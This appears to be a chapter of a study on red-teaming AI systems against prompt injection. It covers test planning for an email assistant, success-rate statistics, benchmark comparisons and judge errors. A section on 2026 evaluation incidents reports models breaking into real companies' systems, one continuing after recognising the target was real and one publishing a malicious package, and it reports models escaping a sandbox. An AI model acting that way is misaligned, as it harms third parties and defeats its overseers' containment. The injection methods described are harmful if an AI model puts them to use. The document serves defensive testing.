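*ALIBI* (2026), a study of attacks on language models that analyse malware, cites a 2025 report by the security company Check Point about a malware prototype found in the wild with an embedded prompt injection. A single prototype is little evidence of how common or effective such malware is.

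### Signatures, sandboxes and human reviewers

Most antivirus products still rely on signatures, which match known files, internet addresses or domains. Prompt injection can't stop a signature from matching, and padding a file doesn't change the address of the server it contacts. But even a small change to a file gives it a new fingerprint, and signatures cannot reliably detect new malware.

Analysts can also run a program in a sandbox and observe what it does, so adding harmless code that never runs doesn't help the attacker. Gimenez and colleagues note that sandboxing takes more time and equipment, and that malware can check for a sandbox and do nothing harmful inside it. To save time, a company might sandbox only the files that a static detector scores as suspicious, but malware that scores low enough then evades the detector and never reaches the sandbox.

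Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a person review an assistant's advice before anyone dismisses a serious alert. They would also require the assistant to name the log fields that support any verdict that an alert is harmless, and forbid it to recommend doing nothing unless a program can check the evidence. The reviewer can then read the original log entry instead of relying on a summary that the intruder may have influenced.

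A company could go further and apply the principle of monotone classifiers to the assistant by letting it raise the priority of an alert but never lower it. An injection could then waste an analyst's time but could not hide an attack that another tool had already found. However, this would remove much of the reason for having the assistant, because attacks are rare, most alerts are false alarms, and analysts mainly want help dismissing them.

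## How AI penetration tests and red-team exercises are carried out

Most of the success rates reported so far come from researchers testing defences on public benchmarks. A company that deploys an email assistant has its own tools, files and settings, so someone has to attack that particular system to find out what an intruder could do with it.

### Six kinds of test

The names of the tests overlap in everyday use, but the tests differ in scope, in how much freedom the tester has and in what the client receives.

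| Test | Scope | Tester's freedom | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Known weaknesses | Very little, since a program sends ready-made inputs | A list of possible weaknesses, some of them false alarms |
| Penetration test | One system, within the contract's limits | Any method that the rules allow | Reproducible findings and fixes |
| Red-team exercise | Any route to a harmful outcome, such as a leaked payroll file | The widest, and may include deceiving staff | An account of the routes that worked and those that failed |
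| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks | None, so that scores stay comparable | A score |
| Capability evaluation | What a model is able to do, such as breaking into a computer | Varies, often with the safeguards switched off | An estimate of the model's ability |
| Bug bounty | Whatever the company opens to outsiders | Own choice of method and time, within published rules | Separate reports, with payment for valid ones |

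A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, and is easily mistaken for a test of defences. A model that solves hard hacking exercises could be dangerous if misused, but its score doesn't measure how easily an attacker could hijack an assistant built on it.

Many companies call all six red-teaming. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed industry cases and research and found it unclear what the term meant or how the practice related to red-teaming in cybersecurity. They thought it a valuable umbrella term, but argued that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater". A client can avoid some of this confusion by specifying what the exercise should produce, so that one who needs fixes does not end up with a score.

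### What changes when the target is a model

A tester who finds an SQL injection flaw can usually repeat the attack at will. A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt injection may work once and fail a minute later. Testers can still reproduce the attack's success rate, so SC Media, a cybersecurity trade publication, goes too far in concluding that standard methods cannot produce reproducible exploits for AI systems. If an injection hijacks an email assistant in about a third of 50 attempts, a second team with the same model version, settings and mailbox should get a similar result. Randomness mostly misleads testers who try each attack only once. An injection that works one time in five has an 80% chance of failing on a single attempt, but only an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row.

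Results also go out of date, because a provider may update the model and the material that users give it changes over time. SC Media recommends measuring the system's behaviour at launch and repeating the attacks periodically.

Repairs also differ from those for ordinary software, because no single line of code causes a model to follow instructions in a stranger's email. A company that uses another company's model often cannot retrain it, and may instead have to add a filter or limit the assistant's permissions, for example.

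A model can do harm through what it writes as well as through what it gives access to. A stolen file is easy to recognise, but people may disagree about whether a reply on medicine is dangerous, so testers need to define what counts as harmful before they start. SC Media argues that AI testing can't follow the usual sequence of reconnaissance, exploitation and later stages, because compromising a model gives an attacker nothing like control of a server. This is plausible for a chatbot that only writes text, but an attacker who controls an email assistant that can open and send files has gained access in the ordinary sense.

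The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) follows much the same sequence. It comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guides. The manual has eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described these phases in July, when the text was still a draft open for comment. The phases suit penetration tests as well as red-team exercises.

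### Planning a test of the email assistant

Suppose a company hires a team to attack an AI email assistant before giving it to staff. In the planning phase, the company and the team agree on objectives, skills and rules of engagement. The red-teaming guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) includes roles for an expert on AI systems and the manager responsible for the target system. It also provides for testing before and after release.

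The testers need written permission. The company can consent only for its own systems, so the provider of the underlying model should also agree. Otherwise, the provider may mistake the test for a real attack and close the account. The rules of the test state the dates, the systems in scope, how the testers will store any harmful text they obtain, and whom they must call if something goes wrong. The company worries most about a stranger who can only send emails and wants a private file, so the testers adopt that threat model.

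The testers then decide how much inside knowledge to use. An outside attacker wouldn't see the assistant's standing instructions or the scores from its filters, but testers with only two weeks will find more with that access. When government testers from the US and UK attacked its classifiers, Anthropic gave them design documents, live classifier scores and versions of the model that ranged from unprotected to fully protected. The testers could develop an attack on the unprotected version and then refine it against stronger defences. A team testing the email assistant can do the same by first switching off the mail filter. The team must disclose this in its report, because an attacker without this help would need more time.

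Instead of using real mailboxes, the company creates 20 accounts for fictional employees, fills them with made-up mail and files, and puts a different random string in each file. The testers try to get the assistant to send files to an outside address they own. If one of the strings arrives there, a program can record a leak without anyone interpreting the assistant's words. The assistant might instead summarise a file and leave out the string, so each file also contains an invented fact, such as a salary, that the testers look for by hand.

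### Mapping the ways in

During reconnaissance, the testers find out what an outsider could learn about the assistant. For example, NeuralTrust describes inferring a system's model family from the way it refuses unsafe requests. This would help an attacker, since Jain and colleagues found that successful attacks carry over much better to the same model than to a different one.

To map the attack surface, the testers list every way a stranger's text can reach the model. These include message bodies, subject lines, attachments, calendar invitations and any web page the assistant opens from a link. The testers also record where data can leave the system and which checks it passes on the way. They then compare the map with published lists of threats to find anything they missed.

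The best-known list is the Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications, which OWASP (2026) updated in September. The table lists the ten risks in the order given in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* and adds a question that each might raise about the email assistant.

| Risk | Question for the testers |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Can a stranger's message make the assistant act for the stranger? |
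| Sensitive information disclosure | Can one employee get it to reveal another's mail? |
| Excessive agency | Can it do things that nobody needs it to do, such as deleting the archive? |
| Supply chain | Could someone have altered the model or an add-on before the company installed it? |
| Data and model poisoning | Does it learn from mail that strangers can write? |
| Unbounded consumption | Can one message set off an endless and expensive series of tool calls? |
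| Misinformation | Do its summaries contain invented dates or sums? |
| Hidden context exposure | Do its standing instructions contain a password that it could reveal? |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Can a planted document distort the index it uses to search files? |
| Improper output handling | Does other software run its output without checking it? |

ATLAS, from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, is a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It follows an attack from gathering information to doing damage, which helps testers check that they have tried whole sequences of steps. The OWASP Top 10 instead lists things that can go wrong, and OWASP has mapped these ten risks to ATLAS and eight other frameworks. OWASP (2026) also has a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which covers assistants that act through tools.

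Both lists help testers find gaps in a test plan, but they are poor measures of how thorough a test was, because a tester can mark the first item in the Top 10 as covered after trying a single old prompt injection.

### From an injection to a finding

In the exploitation phase, the testers write 40 injections, some designed to get past the company's mail filter. They send each one to a dummy account, ask the assistant to summarise the morning's mail, and do this five times in fresh sessions. Eleven of the 40 cause at least one leak.

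The testers run the most successful injection another 50 times, because its first five results may have been luck. The assistant leaks a file in 18 of the 50 runs, an attack success rate of 36% per attempt, though with so few runs the true rate could be several percentage points higher or lower. The testers also run the assistant 50 times without any injection, and it never leaks a file, so the injection is very probably the cause of the leaks.

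A stranger can send more than one email. The manual's metrics include pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.36$ and five emails, this comes to 89%. The true figure would be lower if the attempts tended to fail together, for example because the filter blocks all five copies once it recognises one.

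In the persistence phase, the testers check whether an attack outlasts the session in which it began. This assistant keeps notes on its owner's preferences, so they try to plant a false note and then delete the email that carried the injection. When they check the next day, the assistant does not act on the false note. In this phase they also test escalation, which means getting the assistant to do things it should not be able to do for this user. They discover that it can open a shared folder meant only for managers.

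In the impact assessment, the testers work out what these results mean for the company. Any stranger who knows an employee's email address has a fair chance of obtaining a file from her account or from the managers' folder. The employee only has to ask for a summary of her mail, which she probably does every day. The testers therefore give the finding their highest severity rating. An injection that worked 90% of the time but only made the summaries rude would get a much lower rating.

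The report describes the finding in enough detail for another team to reproduce it, including the model version, the settings, the contents of the mailbox, the number of runs and the help the testers had. NeuralTrust says the manual also calls for results that executives, engineers and compliance staff can each understand. Testers should share the injection itself only with people who need it to fix the flaw.

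### Choosing a fix and attacking it again

The company cannot retrain the rented model, so it considers either making the mail filter stricter or using ordinary code to require the employee's approval before any file goes to a new outside address. It also corrects the permissions on the managers' folder, an ordinary access-control fix that does not involve the model.

The testers try each fix against the original injection, then spend several days designing new injections for it. They also give the assistant 200 harmless tasks to see how often the fix gets in the way. The results might look like this:

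| Fix | Original injection | Best new injection | Harmless tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 50 | Not tried | 0 of 200 |
| Stricter mail filter | 1 of 50 | 16 of 50 | 9 of 200 |
| Approval for new outside addresses | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 12 of 200 |

The two fixes work almost equally well against the original injection, but the new injections show that the filter had learned to recognise only that one attack. Requiring approval interrupts employees slightly more often, but it stops the leak as long as they read what they approve. The assistant can still send files to colleagues without approval, so a stranger who has broken into a colleague's account could collect them there. The company has to close this gap or knowingly accept the risk. *AI security testing*, another guide from OWASP's *AI security testing* project, likewise ends with an estimate of the remaining risk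 and a retest.

After developers fix a vulnerability, the attack that exposed it can serve as a regression test that runs automatically whenever they change the software. The test shows whether the vulnerability has returned, but it is static and cannot replace a new round of attacks. NeuralTrust says the manual also pairs each confirmed attack with a way to detect it, so that those monitoring the system can watch for it.

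A repair can also cover a whole class of attacks. Government testers found a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that Anthropic's classifiers missed them. Anthropic says it restructured its safeguards to remove the underlying weakness, instead of only blocking that jailbreak. Its account gives no attack success rates before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much the new design helped.

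### People, automated attackers and open tools

Microsoft's red team has tested more than 100 generative AI products, and its experience supports testing whole applications instead of models alone. The team begins with what a product can do and where people will use it, because the same weakness matters more in some settings than in others. It found that attackers rarely need to calculate gradients, since rewording a prompt or exploiting a flaw elsewhere in the application often works as well. In one video-processing product, the weak point was an outdated software component of the kind conventional testers look for. The team uses automation to test more widely, but relies on people to decide which risks matter and to judge harms that depend on language, culture or specialist knowledge.

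Automated attackers can keep working after a contract with human testers ends. Hansen (2025), testifying for Google before a US House of Representatives committee, said that the company's internal team constantly attacks Gemini with automated red-teaming. Automation can also build on a person's work. According to Anthropic, the government testers built a system that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it was universal.

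Full automation still has limits. OWASP's *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (2026) compared AI agents working alone with AI guided by a person on live cybersecurity targets. Both reduced the expertise an attacker needed but did not eliminate it. The agents working alone were often noisy and repetitive, while attacks guided by a person could be quieter. The targets were not defences for AI models, so the results may not apply to finding prompt injections. However, they are consistent with the competition described by Nasr and colleagues, in which people found successful injections in scenarios where an automated search had failed.

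The chip company NVIDIA developed garak, an open-source tool that automatically scans language models for vulnerabilities. It sends a model large numbers of ready-made prompts and checks the replies with small programs called detectors. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) introduces the tool with the example of a team that has just launched an internal chatbot built on an open model. Such a team can use a scan as a cheap way to find known weaknesses before hiring anyone to test the chatbot.

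PyRIT, from Microsoft, is more of a toolkit than a scanner. The tester sets a goal and combines components that rewrite an attack, exchange messages with the target and score its replies. This makes adaptive attacks easier to build. Both tools depend on automatic scoring, which can be wrong, so a person should check the important findings.

A company that hires testers faces a similar choice between ready-made and original attacks. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) describes OWASP's criteria for judging vendors. Good signs include attacks that span several turns of conversation, human checks of serious findings, and tests that discover something new. Warning signs are stock jailbreaks presented as the vendor's own work, a promise of complete coverage, and agent tests that examine only the agent's words and ignore its tool calls. Under these criteria,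 a team that asked the email assistant for forbidden text but never checked its outgoing mail would have missed the most important part of the test.

Bug bounties bring in a wider range of people. Anthropic says its public programmes produce many varied reports, while expert teams find subtler weaknesses that take deep technical knowledge to uncover. It also found that working repeatedly with the same testers uncovered more complex flaws than a single evaluation would, because the testers came to know the system. Anthropic and the testers were in contact every day during critical phases. Few buyers of an email assistant could afford this, but they can at least rehire the team that found the first leak and have it attack the repair.

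### Keeping a test inside its limits

A successful test of the email assistant hijacks it, and an automated attacker may be a second agent looking for ways around obstacles. Either agent could reach people who never agreed to take part, so testers need to isolate the test from the outside world. In 2026, several AI companies discovered that their isolation had failed.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reported that in six of the 141,006 evaluation runs reviewed, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside evaluation company, ran the test environment. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between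 the two companies had left the connection open.

In four runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the simulated target, attacked the real company instead and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. It continued after recognising that the system was real. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

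Google had a similar failure. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May during a capture-the-flag exercise run by Irregular. The fictional company again shared its name with a real one, and Gemini had internet access by mistake. It guessed passwords in one case and used login details from a public repository in the other two. It stopped once it identified the companies as real. According to *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (ETV Bharat, 2026), Google considered a public announcement unnecessary because its safety checks had worked as intended. This assessment is generous because Gemini stopped only after it had broken in.

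These were capability evaluations, not tests of defences. To measure what the models could do without the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public models, Anthropic had left these off, though the models had still gone through safety training. The incidents therefore don't show that an attacker defeated the missing safeguards, and they didn't test Anthropic's claim that those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. They are evidence of how the models behave when a test goes wrong and, above all, of how the companies contained their tests.

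Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer of containment, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside partners that run cyber evaluations on models with reduced safeguards to follow stricter rules:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and the evaluators verify this before each evaluation. The only outside connection leads to the model itself.
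- Before the real runs, the model tries to escape from the sandbox under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- The evaluators confirm that the exercise has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for targets elsewhere.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are out of bounds. It gives this as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as a claim about the environment that may turn out to be false.
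- A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model leaves the agreed scope.

None of these measures alone would have prevented every incident that summer. Checking for an open connection would probably have prevented the break-ins by Claude and Gemini, but OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed environment through a previously unknown software flaw. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took unauthorised actions. When a test includes internet access, evaluators can't rely on a sealed network and need clear limits and monitoring that can stop the run.

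A clear division of responsibility also matters. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards, so each side could have expected something different. Written rules of engagement can specify who checks the network and who watches the logs. The companies cannot rely on the model to notice the mistake. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of such severe misbehaviour. It has since added a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution to see what a model does.

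The email assistant's testers can apply the same precautions on a smaller scale. They use a company name and domain that they own, so that the assistant can't confuse an invented firm with a real one. Their mail server delivers only to the dummy accounts and the testers' own address, which they check by trying to send a harmless message elsewhere. If the assistant is allowed to open web pages, they give it copies stored inside the sandbox. A copied page may behave differently from a live one, so the team may miss attacks that would work on the real web. To cover those, the company can plan a separate test with a short list of permitted sites and a person watching who can stop it.

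## What a test result shows and does not show

Suppose the testers try 300 injections on the repaired email assistant and none causes a leak. Whether the company can conclude that such attacks almost never work depends on how the testers chose the injections.

### The rule of three

If every trial has the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians look for the value of $p$ at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

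$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{gives}\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If all 300 trials fail, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the true success rate at about 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were any higher, 300 failures in a row would occur less than one time in twenty. The result is usually written as "below 1% with 95% confidence". The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

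The rule applies when the outcome of each trial is random, as when testers send a model the same injection 300 times in fresh sessions. If the injection never works, its success rate against that model with those settings is very probably below 1%. With only the 50 failures from the retest of the approval rule, the upper limit is about 6%. If testers instead draw 300 different injections at random from a large collection, the rule gives an upper limit on the collection's average success rate.

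An attacker doesn't draw injections at random. If the collection holds a million, as many as 10,000 of them could work every time without breaking the 1% limit, and he needs only one. He can search for it by watching which attempts come close, or write something that the collection lacks. Let $s(z)$ be the probability that injection $z$ works, $D$ the collection, and $A$ everything the attacker could send. The test and the attacker are then concerned with different quantities:

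$$\underbrace{\operatorname*{average}_{z\in D}\, s(z)}_{\text{limited by the test}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\max_{z\in A}\, s(z)}_{\text{sought by the attacker}}$$

The average can be below 1% while the maximum is close to 100%.

### No successes in 720 attempts, then three in five

Two tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced this kind of gap. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", quotes Anthropic's account of the first. Anthropic hired an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack the versions available on 17 July 2026 in 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, in which one safeguard checks what the agent reads and another blocks dangerous actions.

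The rule of three gives a limit of 0.4% for 720 trials. But the testers ran each scenario ten times, and runs of the same scenario tend to end the same way. If they always did, the test would amount to only 72 trials, with a limit of about 4%.

On 26 August, a researcher named Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the attack worked in three of five runs, and that a variant worked in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another. Rehberger warned that these samples were too small to give a general success rate. The 95% interval for three successes in five is 15% to 95%, but even the lower end is far above the 0.4% that Trajectory Labs measured. Both results can be correct, because Trajectory Labs averaged over its own scenarios and Rehberger chose an attack that worked. Anthropic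 may also have changed the product between the two tests.

### Figures for the newest models

The most recent comparison between developers comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in late 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often at least one of 15 prompt injection attacks succeeded against each model. The rate was lowest for Google's Gemini 4 Argon (2.3%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (2.5%), with Anthropic's models close behind, and highest for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (94.3%).

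In the system card published with Claude Opus 5 in July, Anthropic reports a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts on the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark. Gray Swan built the benchmark with the British and American government institutes and several developers. A rate of 2.0% would have put Opus 5 ahead of both Gemini models, so the tracker either leaves Opus 5 out or tests it differently, and the two sources can't be combined into one ranking.

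OpenAI's figures are even harder to compare. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports a robustness score that OpenAI published in October, equivalent to a failure rate of 2.87%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3.1% of single attempts on the IPI benchmark, but the similarity between the two rates is a coincidence if OpenAI tested GPT-6 Sol the way it tested GPT-5.5. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only attacks the company already knew, on one part of the product.

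The IPI benchmark is a static test of 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. The attacks come from a public competition, and Gray Swan selected ones that worked on several models. An attacker who studied one model might find others that work only on that model. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, concludes that developers are getting much better at blocking injections in specific cases, but that preventing them in general is impossible. The benchmark supports the first claim, but no success rate could confirm the second, which rests on how language models process text.

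### Easy targets and hard ones

The pass@k formula, $1-(1-p)^k$, assumes that the $k$ attempts are independent and that each has the same probability $p$ of success. The table compares the formula's predictions with Anthropic's results on the IPI benchmark.

| Model | One attempt | Predicted for 15 attempts | Measured for 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
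| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |

The prediction is too high each time, though rounding makes it imprecise for Opus 5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a longer series for that model, which Anthropic released in 2025. Its failure rates were 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred.

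The most likely reason is that some targets are much easier than others. The easy ones fall early, so later attempts are mostly against targets that have already withstood many. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success against 63% of the targets and no chance against the other 37%. The success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts would then be 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0%, almost exactly those measured. Other mixtures would fit too, including ones where the hard targets can be broken. If each attempt against them had a one in 10,000 chance of success, only about 1% of them would fall within 100 attempts.

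For a company, whether its own assistant is an easy or a hard target therefore matters more than the average rate. If each attempt has a 7.5% chance of breaking an easy target, at least one of ten attempts would succeed more than half the time, and at least one of 40 would succeed about 95% of the time. Against a hard target, 40 attempts would almost certainly all fail.

The Opus 4.5 figures also show how easily a number can be attributed to the wrong test. Narisetty and colleagues attribute them to a test of coding agents against an adaptive attacker, but they come from Agent Red Teaming (ART), an older Gray Swan benchmark with a fixed set of attacks. In the actual coding test, Anthropic found that when Opus 4.5 reasoned at length before acting, an adaptive attacker broke it with 0.3% of single attempts and in 10.0% of cases within 200 attempts. Anthropic has since stopped using ART because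 its newer models were close to perfect on it.

### Attempts, scenarios and settings

For Opus 5, Anthropic also counts successes per attempt and per scenario. The table gives the results without extra safeguards. Each cell shows the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
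|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.45%, 8 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.82%, 4 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 29.7%, 71 of 129 |

Opus 5 has nearly the same success rate per attempt in the first two rows, but the risk is spread differently across scenarios. In the second row, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13. The average of 0.54% would badly understate the risk for a company whose assistant does work similar to that scenario.

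Mythos 5 resisted injections well while coding but poorly while browsing, so a good result in one setting does not guarantee one in another. The attackers also differed, as an automated tool that had practised on earlier models attacked the coding agents, while professional red-teamers wrote the browser attacks. With auto mode on, none of the browser attacks succeeded against either model.

Anthropic describes the threat model for these tests as deliberately permissive. The attacker prepares for the exact scenarios and gets many attempts, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the victim has set up the agent and risks detection with each attempt. This is a fair point about a single victim, but the coding attacker had not practised on Opus 5 itself, and an attacker who had might do better.

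### Time as a measure of effort

A success rate for a fixed number of attempts does not show whether an expert who keeps trying will eventually succeed. Testers therefore often report how long they needed to find a jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which draws on two years of tests. However, finding one for biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert time on one model as on another released six months earlier.

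In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of that team, gives the times behind such a comparison: about ten minutes for the first model and over seven hours for the second. He calls time "a pretty rough metric". The team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, so the ten minutes exclude the work of inventing that attack. The factor of 40 therefore partly reflects the difference between reusing an attack and developing a new one.

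The increase also applies to only one pair of models and one of the best-defended subjects. Davies reports that jailbreaking a single model took about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful requests. Times across developers ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. He attributes the progress mainly to developers' investment in classifiers and training. In a competition the Institute ran with Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly more robust.

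Testing whether a model complies also doesn't fully measure the danger. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains in a note on the comparison that the testers measured whether the model complied, but not whether its answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them.

Results from 2026 fit the same pattern. The Institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours. Gray Swan reports that a single attack on safeguards against chemical misuse succeeds 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both from November. iAfrica reports that such safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, so these rates probably understate how often a persistent attacker could succeed.

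### Who pays for an attack

One reading of the Institute's result is encouraging. Few people can do what a specialist team does in seven hours, and most would give up or choose an easier target. Providers can also close accounts that set off repeated alarms. A rise in attack time from ten minutes to seven hours may be as good as a complete defence against someone acting alone and on impulse.

A test result showing that a jailbreak took hours to find can be less encouraging than it looks, because only the first attacker has to find it. If finding a jailbreak takes seven hours and reusing it takes ten minutes, 100 people who share it spend an average of 14 minutes each. An automated attack also has to be developed only once, although each new search still uses computing time and queries.

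An attacker can reach many victims with one prompt injection, without sharing the attack with other people. Anthropic notes that a single injection on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. If 100,000 agents read the page and the injection works 0.2% of the time, it hijacks about 200 of them, even though the risk to each victim was small.

The first reading is more convincing for jailbreaks that stay private and for developers who fix shared ones within hours. The second fits organised groups and attacks that nobody reports. A developer who wants credit for making attacks harder should therefore also say how quickly it detects and fixes jailbreaks already in circulation. Davies expects attackers to keep improving too, and thinks developers are still a long way from stopping dedicated attackers.

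### When the judge is wrong

All these figures depend on a person or program judging whether each attack succeeded. Niloy and Rahaman had two automated judges rate the same replies. The first was a program that counted any reply as a success unless it was very short or contained a listed refusal phrase. It gave attack success rates of 16.8% for Llama 3 8B and 40.8% for the newer Llama 3.1 8B, which suggested that the newer model was far less safe. When a language model judged the replies, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%.

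The program had missed refusals typed with curly apostrophes because its list contained only straight apostrophes. At least 49 of the newer model's 250 replies were refusals of this kind, and they account for almost 20 of the 24 percentage points between the models. The language model's verdicts may also be wrong, since nobody had properly checked them against human ones. On plain harmful requests to another model, Mistral 7B, the language model counted 46% as successes and the program counted only 16%.

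Even a good judge can distort a very low rate. Let $a$ be the true success rate, $d$ the share of successes that the judge recognises and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The reported rate is then

$$r = a\,d + (1-a)\,f.$$

If the true success rate is $a = 0.2\%$, and the judge recognises $d = 95\%$ of successes and wrongly records $f = 1\%$ of failures as successes, the reported rate is about 1.2%, six times the true rate. More than four-fifths of the recorded successes would be mistakes. A judge that misses successes can make the reported rate too low. If it recognises only 60% of them, 300 trials without a recorded success put the upper limit on the true rate at 1.7% instead of 1%.

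Rando and colleagues warn that an attack can also mislead the judge, making a strong attack appear to have failed. Testers can avoid much of this problem by checking what a system does instead of what it says. The random strings in the email assistant's files allow such a check, and Anthropic now uses a program to verify successes in its browser test. For Opus 4.5, it had used a language model that rarely missed a successful attack but sometimes counted a failed one as a success.

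### Repeated attacks, paid testers and old results

A large number of attacks can also give a false impression of coverage. If 300 injections are rewordings of ten tricks, and versions of the same trick tend to fail together, the test is closer to ten trials than to 300. The rule of three is too rough for so few trials, but if all ten fail, the exact formula gives a 95% upper limit of 26% on the attack success rate. Gray Swan removed duplicates before choosing its 1,130 attacks. A study by He and colleagues found that automated attackers tend to repeat themselves unless they are rewarded for new strategies.

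Developers often pay for the tests of their own models. Anthropic commissioned the work by Trajectory Labs and uses a Gray Swan tool for its coding and computer tests. Payment alone does not justify rejecting a result, and withholding the scenarios from Anthropic was a sensible precaution. The greater danger is that a developer can choose which tests to commission, publish or retire. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Gray Swan also develops benchmarks with Nvidia, but it published the result that ranked an Nvidia model last.

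A correct result can go out of date within months. In late 2025, Anthropic found that no attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 within 200 attempts when the model operated a computer through its screen and reasoned at length, and promised to develop stronger attacks. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on its successor, Opus 4.6, succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases in this kind of setting, and in 57.1% with safeguards on. The new model may have been less robust, the new attacks stronger, or both. Rando and colleagues add that developers may update a closed model without announcing it, so outsiders cannot tell which version a published result describes.

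### What a report must state

A reader can interpret a success rate only if the report also states:

- what the attacker wanted, knew and could change, and which version of the system the testers attacked, on what date and with which safeguards on
- whether the rate counts attempts or scenarios, how many of each there were, and whether the successes came from a few scenarios
- where the attacks came from, how many different strategies they used, and whether the testers adapted them to this defence
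- how much time, skill, computing power and inside help the testers had
- who or what judged the results, and how often a person agreed with the judge
- how many harmless tasks the defence interrupted
- who paid for the test, and who could prevent publication

Narisetty and colleagues make a suitably limited claim about their test of Progent, the system that checks an agent's tool calls against fixed rules. They present it as one small result, with a weak model and a single kind of handmade attack. They say the result is consistent with the idea that fixed rules are harder to defeat, but doesn't establish it.

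A complete statement for the email assistant might read as follows. Over nine days in October, two testers who knew about the approval rule tried to make the current version send a planted file to an outside address. They wrote 60 injections based on 14 ideas and tried each injection five times. A program checked the outgoing mail, a person read the summaries, and neither found a leak. The approval rule interrupted 12 of 200 harmless tasks.

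The company can infer that two well-informed testers tried for nine days and failed, but not that fewer than 1% of attacks would succeed, even though the testers made 300 attempts. Its best reason to trust the repair is that ordinary code holds back each file until the employee approves the new address, and a reviewer can check that code.
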